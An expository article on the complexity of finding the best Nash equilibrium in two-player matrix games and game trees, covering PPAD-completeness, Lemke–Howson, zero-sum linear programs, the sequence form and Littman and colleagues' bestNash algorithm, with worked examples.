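# How hard it is to find the best Nash equilibrium: two-player matrix games and game trees

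## Games, game trees and what "best equilibrium" means

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly random, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have several, and the players may do far better in one than in another. For example, two firms can stay stuck with an inferior technical standard because neither profits from switching by itself, although both would profit from switching together. A computer can find the best equilibrium quickly for some kinds of game, but nobody knows a fast general method for others.

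Whether the computation matters depends on how one interprets an equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, point out that a biological system may settle into an equilibrium without anyone computing it. But if an equilibrium is an agreement that the players negotiate or an adviser proposes, someone with limited computing power has to find it. An adviser would presumably also want to propose a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

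### Matrix games and their equilibria

In a bimatrix game, Player 1 picks one of m rows and Player 2 simultaneously picks one of n columns. Matrix A lists Player 1's payoffs and matrix B lists Player 2's. These games are general-sum, meaning the payoffs need not add up to zero, so the players' interests may partly agree.

In an example from the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must choose a side of the road. Both sides are equally good in the textbook's version. Suppose instead that the cars have their steering wheels on the right, so drivers see better when both keep left. In each cell below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

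| | Player 2 keeps left | Player 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, switching alone cuts a driver's payoff from 2 to 0, so this is an equilibrium. If both keep right, switching alone cuts it from 1 to 0, so this is an equilibrium too. Both drivers prefer the left-hand equilibrium, but neither can move them there from the right-hand one by switching alone.

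There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its payoff is the average of the payoffs in the cells, weighted by their probabilities. If Player 2 keeps left with probability q, Player 1 expects 2q from keeping left and 1 − q from keeping right. These are equal at q = 1/3, so Player 1 then has no reason to prefer either side and can randomise. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Player 2. When each driver keeps left with probability 1/3, both are on the left with probability 1/9, both on the right with probability 4/9, and on different sides with probability 4/9. Each expects 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 2/3. The total payoff is 4 in the good equilibrium, 2 in the bad one and 4/3 in the mixed one.

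If Player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and Player 2 uses y, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if no single row would give Player 1 more than xᵀAy against y, and no single column would give Player 2 more than xᵀBy against x. Checking single rows and columns is enough because a mixed deviation earns a weighted average of what its rows or columns earn. So verifying a proposed equilibrium takes m + n comparisons, however hard it was to find.

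### Games as trees

A game tree (also called the extensive form) describes a game in which moves follow one another. Play begins at the root. Each non-leaf node belongs to a player, who chooses which branch to follow, and each leaf has a payoff for each player. A player's strategy specifies a choice, or a probability for each choice, at all of that player's nodes, even those that play never reaches. In *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees*, Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2012) compute the value of a set of strategies from the bottom up. The value of a leaf is its payoffs, and the value of any other node is the average of its children's values, weighted by the probabilities with which the player there chooses them.

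Chance nodes and information sets let trees represent many more games. At a chance node, fixed probabilities determine the next move instead of a player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, so the player must act in the same way, or with the same probabilities, at all of them. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates both with Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. The root is a chance node that deals each player one card, and each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. If Player 1 holds the Queen, Player 1 cannot tell whether Player 2 holds the Jack or the King, so the nodes after these two deals form one information set. When every information set is a single node, the players always know all earlier moves and the game has perfect information (Littman and colleagues call this "complete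 information"). A tree without chance nodes is deterministic.

Game theorists usually also assume perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they earlier knew or did. Without it, two ways of randomising can give different results. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a player who may have to move twice in a row and, at the second move, cannot remember having made the first. The player gets a payoff of 100 by going left and then right. If the player randomly picks a complete plan before play, they can never get the 100, because the two nodes look the same to them and the plan must choose the same move at both. By tossing a fair coin at each node instead, the player would get it a quarter of the time. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that with perfect recall the two ways of randomising can produce exactly the same outcomes.

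### Turning a matrix into a tree

Any bimatrix game can be written as a game tree. Player 1 moves at the root, with one branch for each row. Each branch leads to a node where Player 2 picks a column, and each column leads to a leaf with the payoffs from the matching cell. All of Player 2's nodes are in a single information set, so Player 2 chooses without knowing Player 1's move, which is equivalent to both players choosing simultaneously.

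The tree has one leaf per cell, so it is about as large as the matrix, and it has the same equilibria. A hardness result for matrix games therefore also applies to trees with hidden information. A tree can also be converted to a matrix, but the matrix can be much larger than the tree, because it needs a row or column for every complete plan a player could follow. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a tree with five leaves whose matrix has sixteen cells, and in general the growth is exponential.

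If the information set is removed from the drivers' game, Player 2 sees which side Player 1 has taken. The bad equilibrium survives even though Player 2 can now simply follow Player 1. Suppose Player 2's strategy is to keep right whatever Player 1 does. Player 1's best reply is then to keep right, both get 1, and neither gains by deviating alone. This equilibrium depends on an empty threat, because if Player 1 did keep left, Player 2 would get 0 by keeping right and 2 by keeping left.

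A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such threats out. It must be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every subtree that forms a game of its own. When Player 2 can see the first move, each of Player 2's nodes starts a subgame, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has both drivers keeping left. If the information set is restored, those nodes no longer start subgames, because Player 2 does not know which of them play has reached. The only subgame is then the entire game, so all three equilibria of the matrix are subgame perfect. On trees, Littman and colleagues use "equilibrium" to mean a subgame-perfect one, so their best equilibrium is the best among those.

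### Four meanings of "best"

Littman and colleagues consider four objectives, and a small tree from their paper shows that these can favour different equilibria. Player 2 moves first and can end the game with payoffs (1000, 4), where Player 1's payoff comes first. Otherwise Player 1 chooses between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 gets 2 either way, so is indifferent. Player 2 does best to let Player 1 move if Player 1 would choose (2, 100), and to end the game at (1000, 4) if Player 1 would choose (2, 3). Each case is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. No equilibrium in which Player 1 randomises beats the better of these two on any of the objectives.

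| Objective | What it maximises | Equilibrium (2, 100) | Equilibrium (1000, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | V₁ + V₂ | 102 | 1004 |
| Fairest | min(V₁, V₂) | 2 | 4 |
| Single maximum | max(V₁, V₂) | 100 | 1000 |
| Best for Player 1 | V₁ | 2 | 1000 |
| Best for Player 2 | V₂ | 100 | 4 |

V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs. The last two rows are the same objective applied to different players. Unless another objective is named, "optimal equilibrium" below means the social optimum, the equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs.

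As Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's preferences or the equilibria, but it can change which outcome has the highest sum. Dividing Player 1's payoffs in the example by 1,000 changes the totals to 100.002 and 5, which makes the other equilibrium the social optimum. Adding payoffs therefore makes sense only if they share a scale, as they do when both are amounts of money and money is what the players care about. Rescaling can also change which outcome has the highest minimum or maximum payoff, but not which outcome is best for a given player.

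Complexity theory is easiest to apply to yes-or-no questions, so researchers usually replace "find the best equilibrium" with a threshold problem: given a game and a number r, is there an equilibrium whose objective is at least r? In the drivers' matrix game, with the sum as the objective, the answer is yes for r = 3 and no for r = 5. Anyone who can compute the best value can solve the threshold problem by comparing that value with r, so optimisation is at least as hard as the threshold problem. Conversely, anyone who can solve the threshold problem can close in on the best value by solving it repeatedly, halving the range of possible values each time. Gilboa and Zemel asked whether some equilibrium gives every player at least r, which is the threshold problem for the "fairest" objective.

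### Easy problems, hard problems and P versus NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most c·nᵏ, for some constants c and k. Computer scientists treat this as the dividing line between efficient and inefficient methods. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, defends the convention by considering how much a faster computer helps. Doubling the computer's speed lets a method that needs 2ⁿ steps handle inputs that are longer by one, while a method that needs n² steps can handle inputs about 1.4 times as long. For games, the input is the full matrix or the full tree. The tree of chess has around 10¹⁵⁰ nodes, by Shoham and Leyton-Brown's figure, so even a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree is useless in practice for chess.

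P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In Roughgarden's example, a company has 150 employees, many of whom do not get along, and needs a committee of fifteen who are all compatible. A proposed committee is quick to check, but finding one by trying them all means going through more than 10¹⁵ possibilities. This is the clique problem, where the goal is to find a group of points in a network that all connect to one another. The threshold problem for bimatrix games is also in NP. If a good enough equilibrium exists, there is one whose probabilities are fractions short enough to write down, and checking it takes the m + n comparisons described above plus a check of the payoffs against the threshold.

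A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. To reduce the clique problem to the threshold problem, for example, one needs a polynomial-time procedure that turns every network into a game that has a good enough equilibrium exactly when the network has a large enough clique. Any fast algorithm for the threshold problem would then give a fast algorithm for the clique problem. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Tens of thousands of problems in NP, including clique, are NP-hard, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others. Two other classes, PPAD and ∃R, also matter for equilibria. PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, and ∃R concerns systems of polynomial equations and inequalities.

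All this depends on P and NP being different classes. That was still unproven as of 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, though AI systems had settled two related questions that autumn. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. It also gives nothing new for some other NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP either, because circuits that only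 add and multiply numbers could be much weaker than ordinary computation.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell only from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the November one. He thinks a proof could come at any time. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He adds that even if P ≠ NP, software can still work perfectly well on the instances people care about, and this applies to NP-hard problems about equilibria too.

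Five features of a game, or of the solution one asks for, bear on whether finding the best equilibrium is easy or hard:

- chance, meaning whether dice or shuffled cards decide some of the moves;
- the number of players, where going from two to three may already matter;
- hidden information, of which the bimatrix game is a very simple case;
- exactness, since one might accept a strategy profile from which players can still gain a little by deviating;
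- correlation, meaning whether the players randomise independently or follow private recommendations from a mediator.

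## Finding any equilibrium: a solution always exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. A search for any equilibrium therefore always has a solution. A search for an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least r may have none, just as a network may have no clique of the required size.

The question "does this game have an equilibrium?" is therefore trivial. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-complete, for the technical reason that NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to this one is always yes. The search can still be hard, since knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't show which strategies form it.

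### Why the search is probably not NP-hard

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou gave an argument that also applies to finding an equilibrium. If finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game were NP-hard, there would be two fast procedures. One would turn any network into a game, and the other would turn any equilibrium of that game into either a large enough clique or a correct report that the network has none.

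If a network has no such clique, there normally seems to be no short proof of this, because a proof would have to rule out most of the candidate groups. But the first procedure turns the network into a game, and the game has an equilibrium, which would serve as a proof however long it took to find. A sceptic could construct the game, check the equilibrium with m + n comparisons, run the second procedure and get the answer "no clique".

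Every "no" answer to a problem in NP would then have a short proof that is quick to check. This would mean that NP = coNP. According to Roughgarden, researchers disbelieve this as strongly as they disbelieve P = NP. The argument doesn't apply to the best equilibrium, because a game may have no equilibrium that reaches the threshold. Deciding whether it has one is NP-hard.

### Following a path to an equilibrium

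The obvious way to find an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is to guess which rows and columns the players use with positive probability. An algorithm then looks for probabilities on the guessed columns that make every guessed row a best reply, and probabilities on the guessed rows that make every guessed column a best reply. Both are systems of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. If both have solutions, together they form an equilibrium. But a game with m rows and n columns has (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) possible guesses, which is 9 for the drivers' game and more than 10¹⁸ for a game with 30 rows and 30 columns. Going through all the guesses can also find the best equilibrium, if the algorithm maximises each player's payoff within each guess and keeps the highest total.

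The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path instead. In the drivers' game, strategies 1 and 2 are Player 1's left and right, and strategies 3 and 4 are Player 2's left and right. The algorithm replaces the probabilities with non-negative weights x and y, which need not add up to 1 but must satisfy Bᵀx ≤ 1 for every column and Ay ≤ 1 for every row. These constraints limit each player's weight on left to at most 1/2 and weight on right to at most 1, so each player's possible weights form a rectangle.

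Each corner is labelled with the player's own strategies that have zero weight and with the opponent's strategies whose inequalities hold with equality, which makes those strategies best replies.

| Player 1's corner x | Labels | Player 2's corner y | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2 | (0, 0) | 3, 4 |
| (1/2, 0) | 2, 3 | (1/2, 0) | 1, 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 4 | (0, 1) | 2, 3 |
| (1/2, 1) | 3, 4 | (1/2, 1) | 1, 2 |

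If two corners have all four labels between them, every strategy is either unused or a best reply. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 then gives an equilibrium. The one exception is the pair with all weights zero, which has all four labels but isn't a pair of strategies. The algorithm uses it as an artificial starting point.

From there, the algorithm drops one label, say 1. Player 1's corner moves along an edge to (1/2, 0), which has labels 2 and 3. Player 2's corner has labels 3 and 4, so the pair has label 3 twice and lacks label 1. The algorithm then drops label 3 from Player 2's corner by moving that corner to (1/2, 0), which brings back label 1. The pair now has all four labels and gives the equilibrium where both drivers keep left.

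In larger games the path can be much longer, but it can't branch or loop. Every pair that lacks only the chosen label has exactly one duplicate label, so there are two possible moves, one from each corner that has the duplicate. One move leads back along the path and the other continues it. This assumes there are no ties between labels, which a tie-breaking rule can ensure. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can only end at an equilibrium. This gives another proof of Nash's theorem for two players. It also explains why games without such ties have an odd number of equilibria: each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and all of them are equilibria except the artificial start.

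Lemke–Howson can stop at a bad equilibrium. If the algorithm drops label 2 first in the drivers' game, it ends with both drivers on the right, and no choice of first label leads from the start to the mixed equilibrium. Computing the equilibrium that Lemke–Howson reaches is PSPACE-complete, so it is presumably much harder than computing any one equilibrium. The path can also be exponentially long in the size of the game.

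### PPAD and the End-of-the-Line problem

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD largely to capture this kind of search. The definition uses a directed network whose points are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The input contains two small circuits rather than a list of the points. One circuit computes a point's successor and the other computes its predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v if v is the successor of u and u is the predecessor of v. Each point has at most one arrow in and one out, so the network consists of paths, cycles and isolated points.

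The input also gives a point where a path starts. That path must end somewhere, so the network has at least one other endpoint. The End-of-the-Line problem is to find an endpoint other than the given start, on this path or any other. Following the arrows from the start always finds one, but it can take about 2ⁿ steps. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson paths have a consistent direction and each step is easy to compute.

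The much harder part was showing that every problem in PPAD reduces to finding an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first did this for games with four players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen and Deng and, independently, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou soon extended the result to three players. In 2006, Chen and Deng proved it for two players, so finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete.

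Roughgarden outlines the chain of reductions. The first step draws the paths of an End-of-the-Line network inside a cube. The second defines a continuous function from the cube to itself whose fixed points (the points it doesn't move) lie only where the paths end. The third constructs a game with many players, in which the players' probabilities represent numbers and small groups of players do arithmetic on them.

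One such group of players multiplies two probabilities. Players a and b play 1 with probabilities p and q. Player c chooses between two bets. The first pays 1 if a and b both play 1, and the second pays 1 if player d plays 1. Player d gets 1 for playing 1 when c takes the first bet, and for playing 0 when c takes the second. If d played 1 with a probability above pq, c would take the second bet, and d would do better by always playing 0. If the probability were below pq, c would take the first bet, and d would do better by always playing 1. So in equilibrium d plays 1 with probability pq. The last reduction divides all the players into two groups and has one player act for each group, with extra payoffs that keep either from neglecting any of the roles.

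### What PPAD-completeness means for running time

If a polynomial-time algorithm could find one equilibrium of every bimatrix game, then every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness would be, because PPAD problems are all easy if P = NP but might be easy even if P ≠ NP. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes the search as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that a solution always exists.

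There is some direct evidence that PPAD is hard. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that an algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case to find an approximate fixed point if it can only evaluate the function at points of its choice. But an algorithm that can also examine the function's description might be faster, so this doesn't prove that PPAD is hard. AI systems don't seem to have resolved the question either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, includes a theorem about PPAD but no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

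Even if PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, they may have one that takes less than exponential time and is far faster than following the path. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis has such an intermediate running time, about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) for formulas with n variables, ignoring constants in the exponent. It doesn't automatically speed up the search for equilibria, because translating that search into a logical formula may add too many variables. Fortnow describes this obstacle for the travelling salesman problem on the Computational Complexity blog.

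### Why three players bring in irrational numbers

A bimatrix game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also rational. Player 1 is indifferent between two rows when their average payoffs, weighted by Player 2's probabilities, are equal. This is a linear equation in those probabilities. With three players, the weights are products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equation is generally not linear.

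Some three-player games have only irrational equilibria, so no algorithm can write their exact equilibrium probabilities as fractions. This is why the PPAD-completeness results for three or more players concern approximate equilibria with an exponentially small error. To see how an irrational probability can arise, suppose Player 3 chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 if Players 1 and 2 both go left, and 0 otherwise. If Players 1 and 2 each go left independently with probability p, Player 3 is indifferent when 2p² = 1, so p = 1/√2, which is irrational.

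Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FixP for the exact problem. It contains the search problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a continuous function built from arithmetic operations. For equilibria, one such function shifts probability towards actions that do better than the player's current strategy. If the player uses action a with probability τ(a), and would gain δ(a) by always playing a instead, the new probability is

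(τ(a) + max(0, δ(a))) / (1 + D), where D is the sum of max(0, δ(b)) over all the player's actions b.

In a matrix game, the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. In an equilibrium no δ(a) is positive, so the map leaves the strategies unchanged. Conversely, at a fixed point, τ(a)·D = max(0, δ(a)) for every action a. If D were positive, every action in use would have a positive δ(a). That is impossible because the average of δ(a), weighted by the probabilities τ(a), is always zero, since a strategy's payoff is the weighted average of its actions' payoffs. So D is zero and no action offers a gain.

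Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FixP-complete for matrix games with three or more players. Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved the same for game trees with perfect recall in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025). They apply the fixed-point function at each information set separately, then use backward induction to rule out gains from deviating at several information sets at once. So hidden information and chance moves don't put the problem in a harder complexity class than it is in for matrix games.

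### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, which makes an equilibrium easy to find. Suppose Player 1's payoffs are as follows, and Player 2's are their negatives.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If Player 1 plays row 1 with probability p, Player 1's expected payoff is 3p − 1 against column 1 and 1 − 2p against column 2. Player 2 wants to minimize this payoff, so Player 1 is guaranteed only the smaller of the two. This guaranteed payoff is largest when the two are equal, at p = 2/5, where Player 1 gets 1/5 on average whatever Player 2 does.

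In a zero-sum game, Player 1 chooses probabilities x and a number v to maximise v, provided that x gives Player 1 at least v on average against every column. Player 2 chooses probabilities y and a number w to minimise w, provided that no row gives Player 1 more than w on average against y. Both problems are linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear expression under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best v equals the best w. Player 1 can't get more than w against the optimal y, and Player 2 can't hold Player 1 below v against the optimal x, so x and y form an equilibrium. This argument fails in general-sum games because minimising Player 1's payoff may not maximise Player 2's.

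All equilibria of a zero-sum game also give the same payoffs. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. In the first, Player 1 doesn't gain by switching to x′, so xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy. In the second, Player 2 doesn't gain by switching to y, so the switch doesn't reduce Player 1's payoff, and x′ᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy′. Together these give xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy′. Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

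Any equilibrium of a zero-sum game is therefore optimal for all four objectives. The proof also applies to zero-sum trees, since each tree has an equivalent matrix. Equilibria can still differ in other ways, such as how many strategies a player mixes.

### Zero-sum trees with hidden information

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed how to solve zero-sum game trees without the exponentially large matrix. Their sequence form has a variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, rather than for each complete plan.

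In Kuhn poker, Player 1 first checks or bets. If Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets, Player 1 must then call or fold. With three possible cards, Player 1 has six information sets with two actions each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. But Player 1 has only 13 sequences. One is empty, and each of the other 12 consists of an action and any earlier moves by Player 1 that lead to it. With 52 different cards instead of three, Player 1 would have about 2 × 10³¹ plans but only 209 sequences.

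The variable for a sequence, called its weight, is the product of the probabilities that the player gives to its moves. For example, if Player 1 checks with a Queen with probability 3/4 and calls a subsequent bet with probability 1/2, the weight of "check" is 3/4 and the weight of "check, call" is 3/8. The weights must satisfy linear equations. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set the weights of the sequences that end with a move there add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. This requires perfect recall, which ensures that all nodes in an information set follow the same sequence of the player's own moves.

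The probability of reaching a leaf is the weight of Player 1's sequence times the weight of Player 2's sequence times the probability of the chance moves on the way. Player 1's expected payoff is thus again xᵀAy, where x and y are now sequence weights and A has at most one non-zero entry per leaf. Write the equations for the two players' weights as Ex = e and Fy = f. For a fixed x, Player 2's best reply minimises xᵀAy subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0. By duality, the minimum equals the maximum of fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, where q has one entry per equation. Player 1 can therefore solve a single linear program:

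maximise fᵀq over x and q, subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

In a two-player zero-sum tree with perfect recall, solving a linear program finds an equilibrium. The program's size is proportional to that of the tree, so this takes polynomial time, with or without chance nodes. The solution gives a weight to each sequence of a player's moves, and dividing that weight by the weight of the sequence without its last move gives the probability of that move. Cheval and colleagues note in their overview of known results that finding one equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player general-sum trees with perfect recall, as it is in bimatrix games.

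### Backward induction

Finding an equilibrium is still easy in game trees with perfect information, even when the payoffs are general-sum. The algorithm, which Littman and colleagues call anyNash, works from the leaves up. At each node where a player moves, it picks the child with the highest value for that player and copies that child's payoffs to the node. At a chance node, it averages the children's payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

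For example, suppose Player 1 can stop with payoffs (3, 3) or continue to a fair coin toss. Heads gives (0, 0), and tails lets Player 2 choose between (4, 5) and (10, 4). The algorithm begins at Player 2's node, which gets the value (4, 5) because Player 2 prefers 5 to 4. The chance node gets the average of (0, 0) and (4, 5), which is (2, 2.5). At the root, Player 1 prefers 3 to 2 and stops.

The algorithm considers each branch once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. The result is subgame perfect, because each player chooses the best move at every node, including nodes that play never reaches. The method also works for more than two players. It fails when an information set contains more than one node, because the best move there depends on how likely play is to have reached each node, which depends on choices higher up the tree.

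If no ties arise when anyNash runs, the equilibrium it finds is the only subgame-perfect one, so it is also the best. Ties make the best equilibrium harder to find. In the small tree with outcomes (2, 100) and (1000, 4), anyNash breaks Player 1's tie arbitrarily, so it may return either equilibrium.

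## Two-player trees without chance or hidden information: an efficient algorithm

anyNash can miss the best subgame-perfect equilibrium only when it meets a tie. Settling each tie in favour of the option with the higher total payoff does not guarantee the equilibrium with the highest total, and it fails even on the small tree from Littman and colleagues. Their 2006 algorithm, bestNash, handles ties correctly and finds the best equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player trees with no chance nodes and no hidden information.

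### Why breaking ties one at a time fails

In the small tree, Player 2 either ends the game at (1000, 4) or passes to Player 1, who chooses between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 gets 2 either way, and the totals are 5 and 102, so the rule selects (2, 100). Player 2 then passes, for a total of 102. If Player 1 chose (2, 3) instead, Player 2 would end the game at (1000, 4), an equilibrium with a total of 1004.

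In the better equilibrium, play never reaches Player 1's node, so Player 1's choice there matters only because it determines what Player 2 would get by passing. Always selecting the option with the lower total also fails. If Player 2's first option were (0, 4) instead of (1000, 4), that rule would again select (2, 3), and Player 2 would end the game with a total of 4 when 102 was possible. The right way to break a tie therefore depends on payoffs elsewhere in the tree.

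*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that running backward induction with every possible way of breaking the ties produces exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies, meaning those in which nobody randomises. But this search can be slow, because 40 independent two-way ties already allow more than 10¹² runs. It also misses every equilibrium in which a player randomises at a tie, and the best equilibrium can be one of those.

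### Carrying every equilibrium payoff up the tree

The bestNash algorithm doesn't break ties on the way up. For each node i, it computes the set of all payoff pairs that the players can get in some equilibrium of the subtree below:

U(i) = {(V₁, V₂) : some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the subtree at i has these payoffs}

At a leaf, this set contains a single pair. At any other node, the algorithm combines the sets of the children. Explaining this for two children is enough, because a choice among a, b and c is equivalent to a choice between a and "b or c", followed by the same player's choice between b and c.

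Let S and T be the sets of the left and right child, let x be the player who moves, and write sₓ for that player's payoff in the pair s. Player x can do three things, and each contributes some payoff pairs to U(i):

- **Go left for certain:** {s ∈ S : sₓ ≥ the smallest tₓ in T}
- **Go right for certain:** {t ∈ T : tₓ ≥ the smallest sₓ in S}
- **Randomise:** {λs + (1 − λ)t : s ∈ S, t ∈ T, sₓ = tₓ, 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1}

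U(i) is the union of these three sets. Littman and colleagues call the first operation mergeLDet, get the second by swapping the children, and call the third mergeRandom.

The first formula compares sₓ with the smallest payoff in T rather than the largest, because the right subtree may have several equilibria and any of them can be part of an equilibrium of the larger tree. Player x is willing to go left if the alternative is the right-hand equilibrium that is worst for x. This works like a credible threat, since the players would be following an equilibrium if play did go right.

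The union contains every equilibrium payoff. Any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the subtree at i includes an equilibrium of each child's subtree, with payoffs s and t. If player x uses both children, x must be indifferent between them, so sₓ = tₓ and the third formula applies. If x only goes left, then sₓ ≥ tₓ, so sₓ is at least x's smallest payoff in T. The same argument works if x only goes right.

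The union also contains nothing else. The two subtrees share no nodes, and with perfect information no player has to make the same choice in both, so any equilibrium on the left can be combined with any equilibrium on the right. Adding an optimal choice at i gives a strategy profile in which no player gains by changing a move at one node. No player gains by changing moves at several nodes either, because some changed move has no other change below it, and undoing that change never makes the deviating player worse off. Repeating this step undoes the entire deviation without any loss to that player.

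On the small tree, the algorithm starts at Player 1's node. Both options give Player 1 a payoff of 2, so all mixtures of (2, 3) and (2, 100) are possible, and the set is {2} × [3, 100]. At the root, Player 2 has three possibilities:

- Passing for certain requires that Player 2 gets at least 4, which leaves {2} × [4, 100].
- Ending the game for certain gives (1000, 4). Player 2 is willing to do this because passing may be worth as little as 3.
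- Randomising requires that passing is worth exactly 4, and gives all mixtures of (2, 4) and (1000, 4), which form the set [2, 1000] × {4}.

The set at the root is therefore {2} × [4, 100] together with [2, 1000] × {4}. Its graph is an L with ends at (2, 100) and (1000, 4). The highest total is 1004, at (1000, 4).

The algorithm then goes back down the tree to find strategies that produce the chosen payoffs. To get (1000, 4), Player 2 must end the game, so Player 1's node must be worth at most 4 to Player 2. If Player 1 would choose (2, 100) with probability q and (2, 3) otherwise, the node is worth 3 + 97q to Player 2, so q can be anything between 0 and 1/97. Infinitely many equilibria therefore have the same payoffs, and the algorithm only has to return one.

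### When randomising beats every fixed choice

Randomising doesn't raise the best total in the small tree, but it does in a second, larger example that Littman and colleagues give. One way of breaking a tie near the bottom of that tree leads to payoffs of (3, 1) and the other leads to (3, 3), but randomising leads to (5, 2), which has the highest total.

A tree with four decisions shows how this can happen. At each of the first three decisions, a player either stops the game or continues to the next decision.

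| Decision | Who moves | Payoffs from stopping | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | (5, 2) | continue to decision 2 |
| 2 | Player 1 | (1, 3) | continue to decision 3 |
| 3 | Player 2 | (0, 2) | continue to decision 4 |
| 4 | Player 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |

Player 1 is indifferent at decision 4. The next table shows what each decision is worth to the players, depending on what Player 1 would do at decision 4.

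| Player 1's choice at decision 4 | Value of 4 | Value of 3 | Value of 2 | Value of 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 4 |
| Always (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | 7 |

Player 2 stops at (5, 2) only if continuing is worth no more than 2. If Player 1 would always choose (3, 3), Player 2 can get 3 by continuing to the end. If Player 1 would always choose (3, 1), Player 2 would stop at decision 3, leaving Player 1 with 0. To avoid that, Player 1 would stop at decision 2, which again gives Player 2 a payoff of 3. So Player 2 continues at decision 1 in both cases.

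If Player 1 would toss a fair coin at decision 4, that decision is worth exactly 2 to Player 2. Player 2 is then willing to continue at decision 3, so Player 1 has no reason to stop at decision 2. Continuing at decision 1 is therefore worth only 2 to Player 2, who is willing to stop there. A biased coin wouldn't work, because Player 2 would either expect more than 2 from the last decision or prefer to stop at decision 3, as in the two fixed cases. In this equilibrium the game ends at the first decision, so nobody tosses the coin.

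The merge operations find this equilibrium without any special treatment:

| Decision | Set of equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|
| 4 | {3} × [1, 3] |
| 3 | [0, 3] × {2} and {3} × [2, 3] |
| 2 | {1} × [2, 3], [1, 3] × {2} and {3} × [2, 3] |
| 1 | {1} × [2, 3], [1, 5] × {2} and {3} × [2, 3] |

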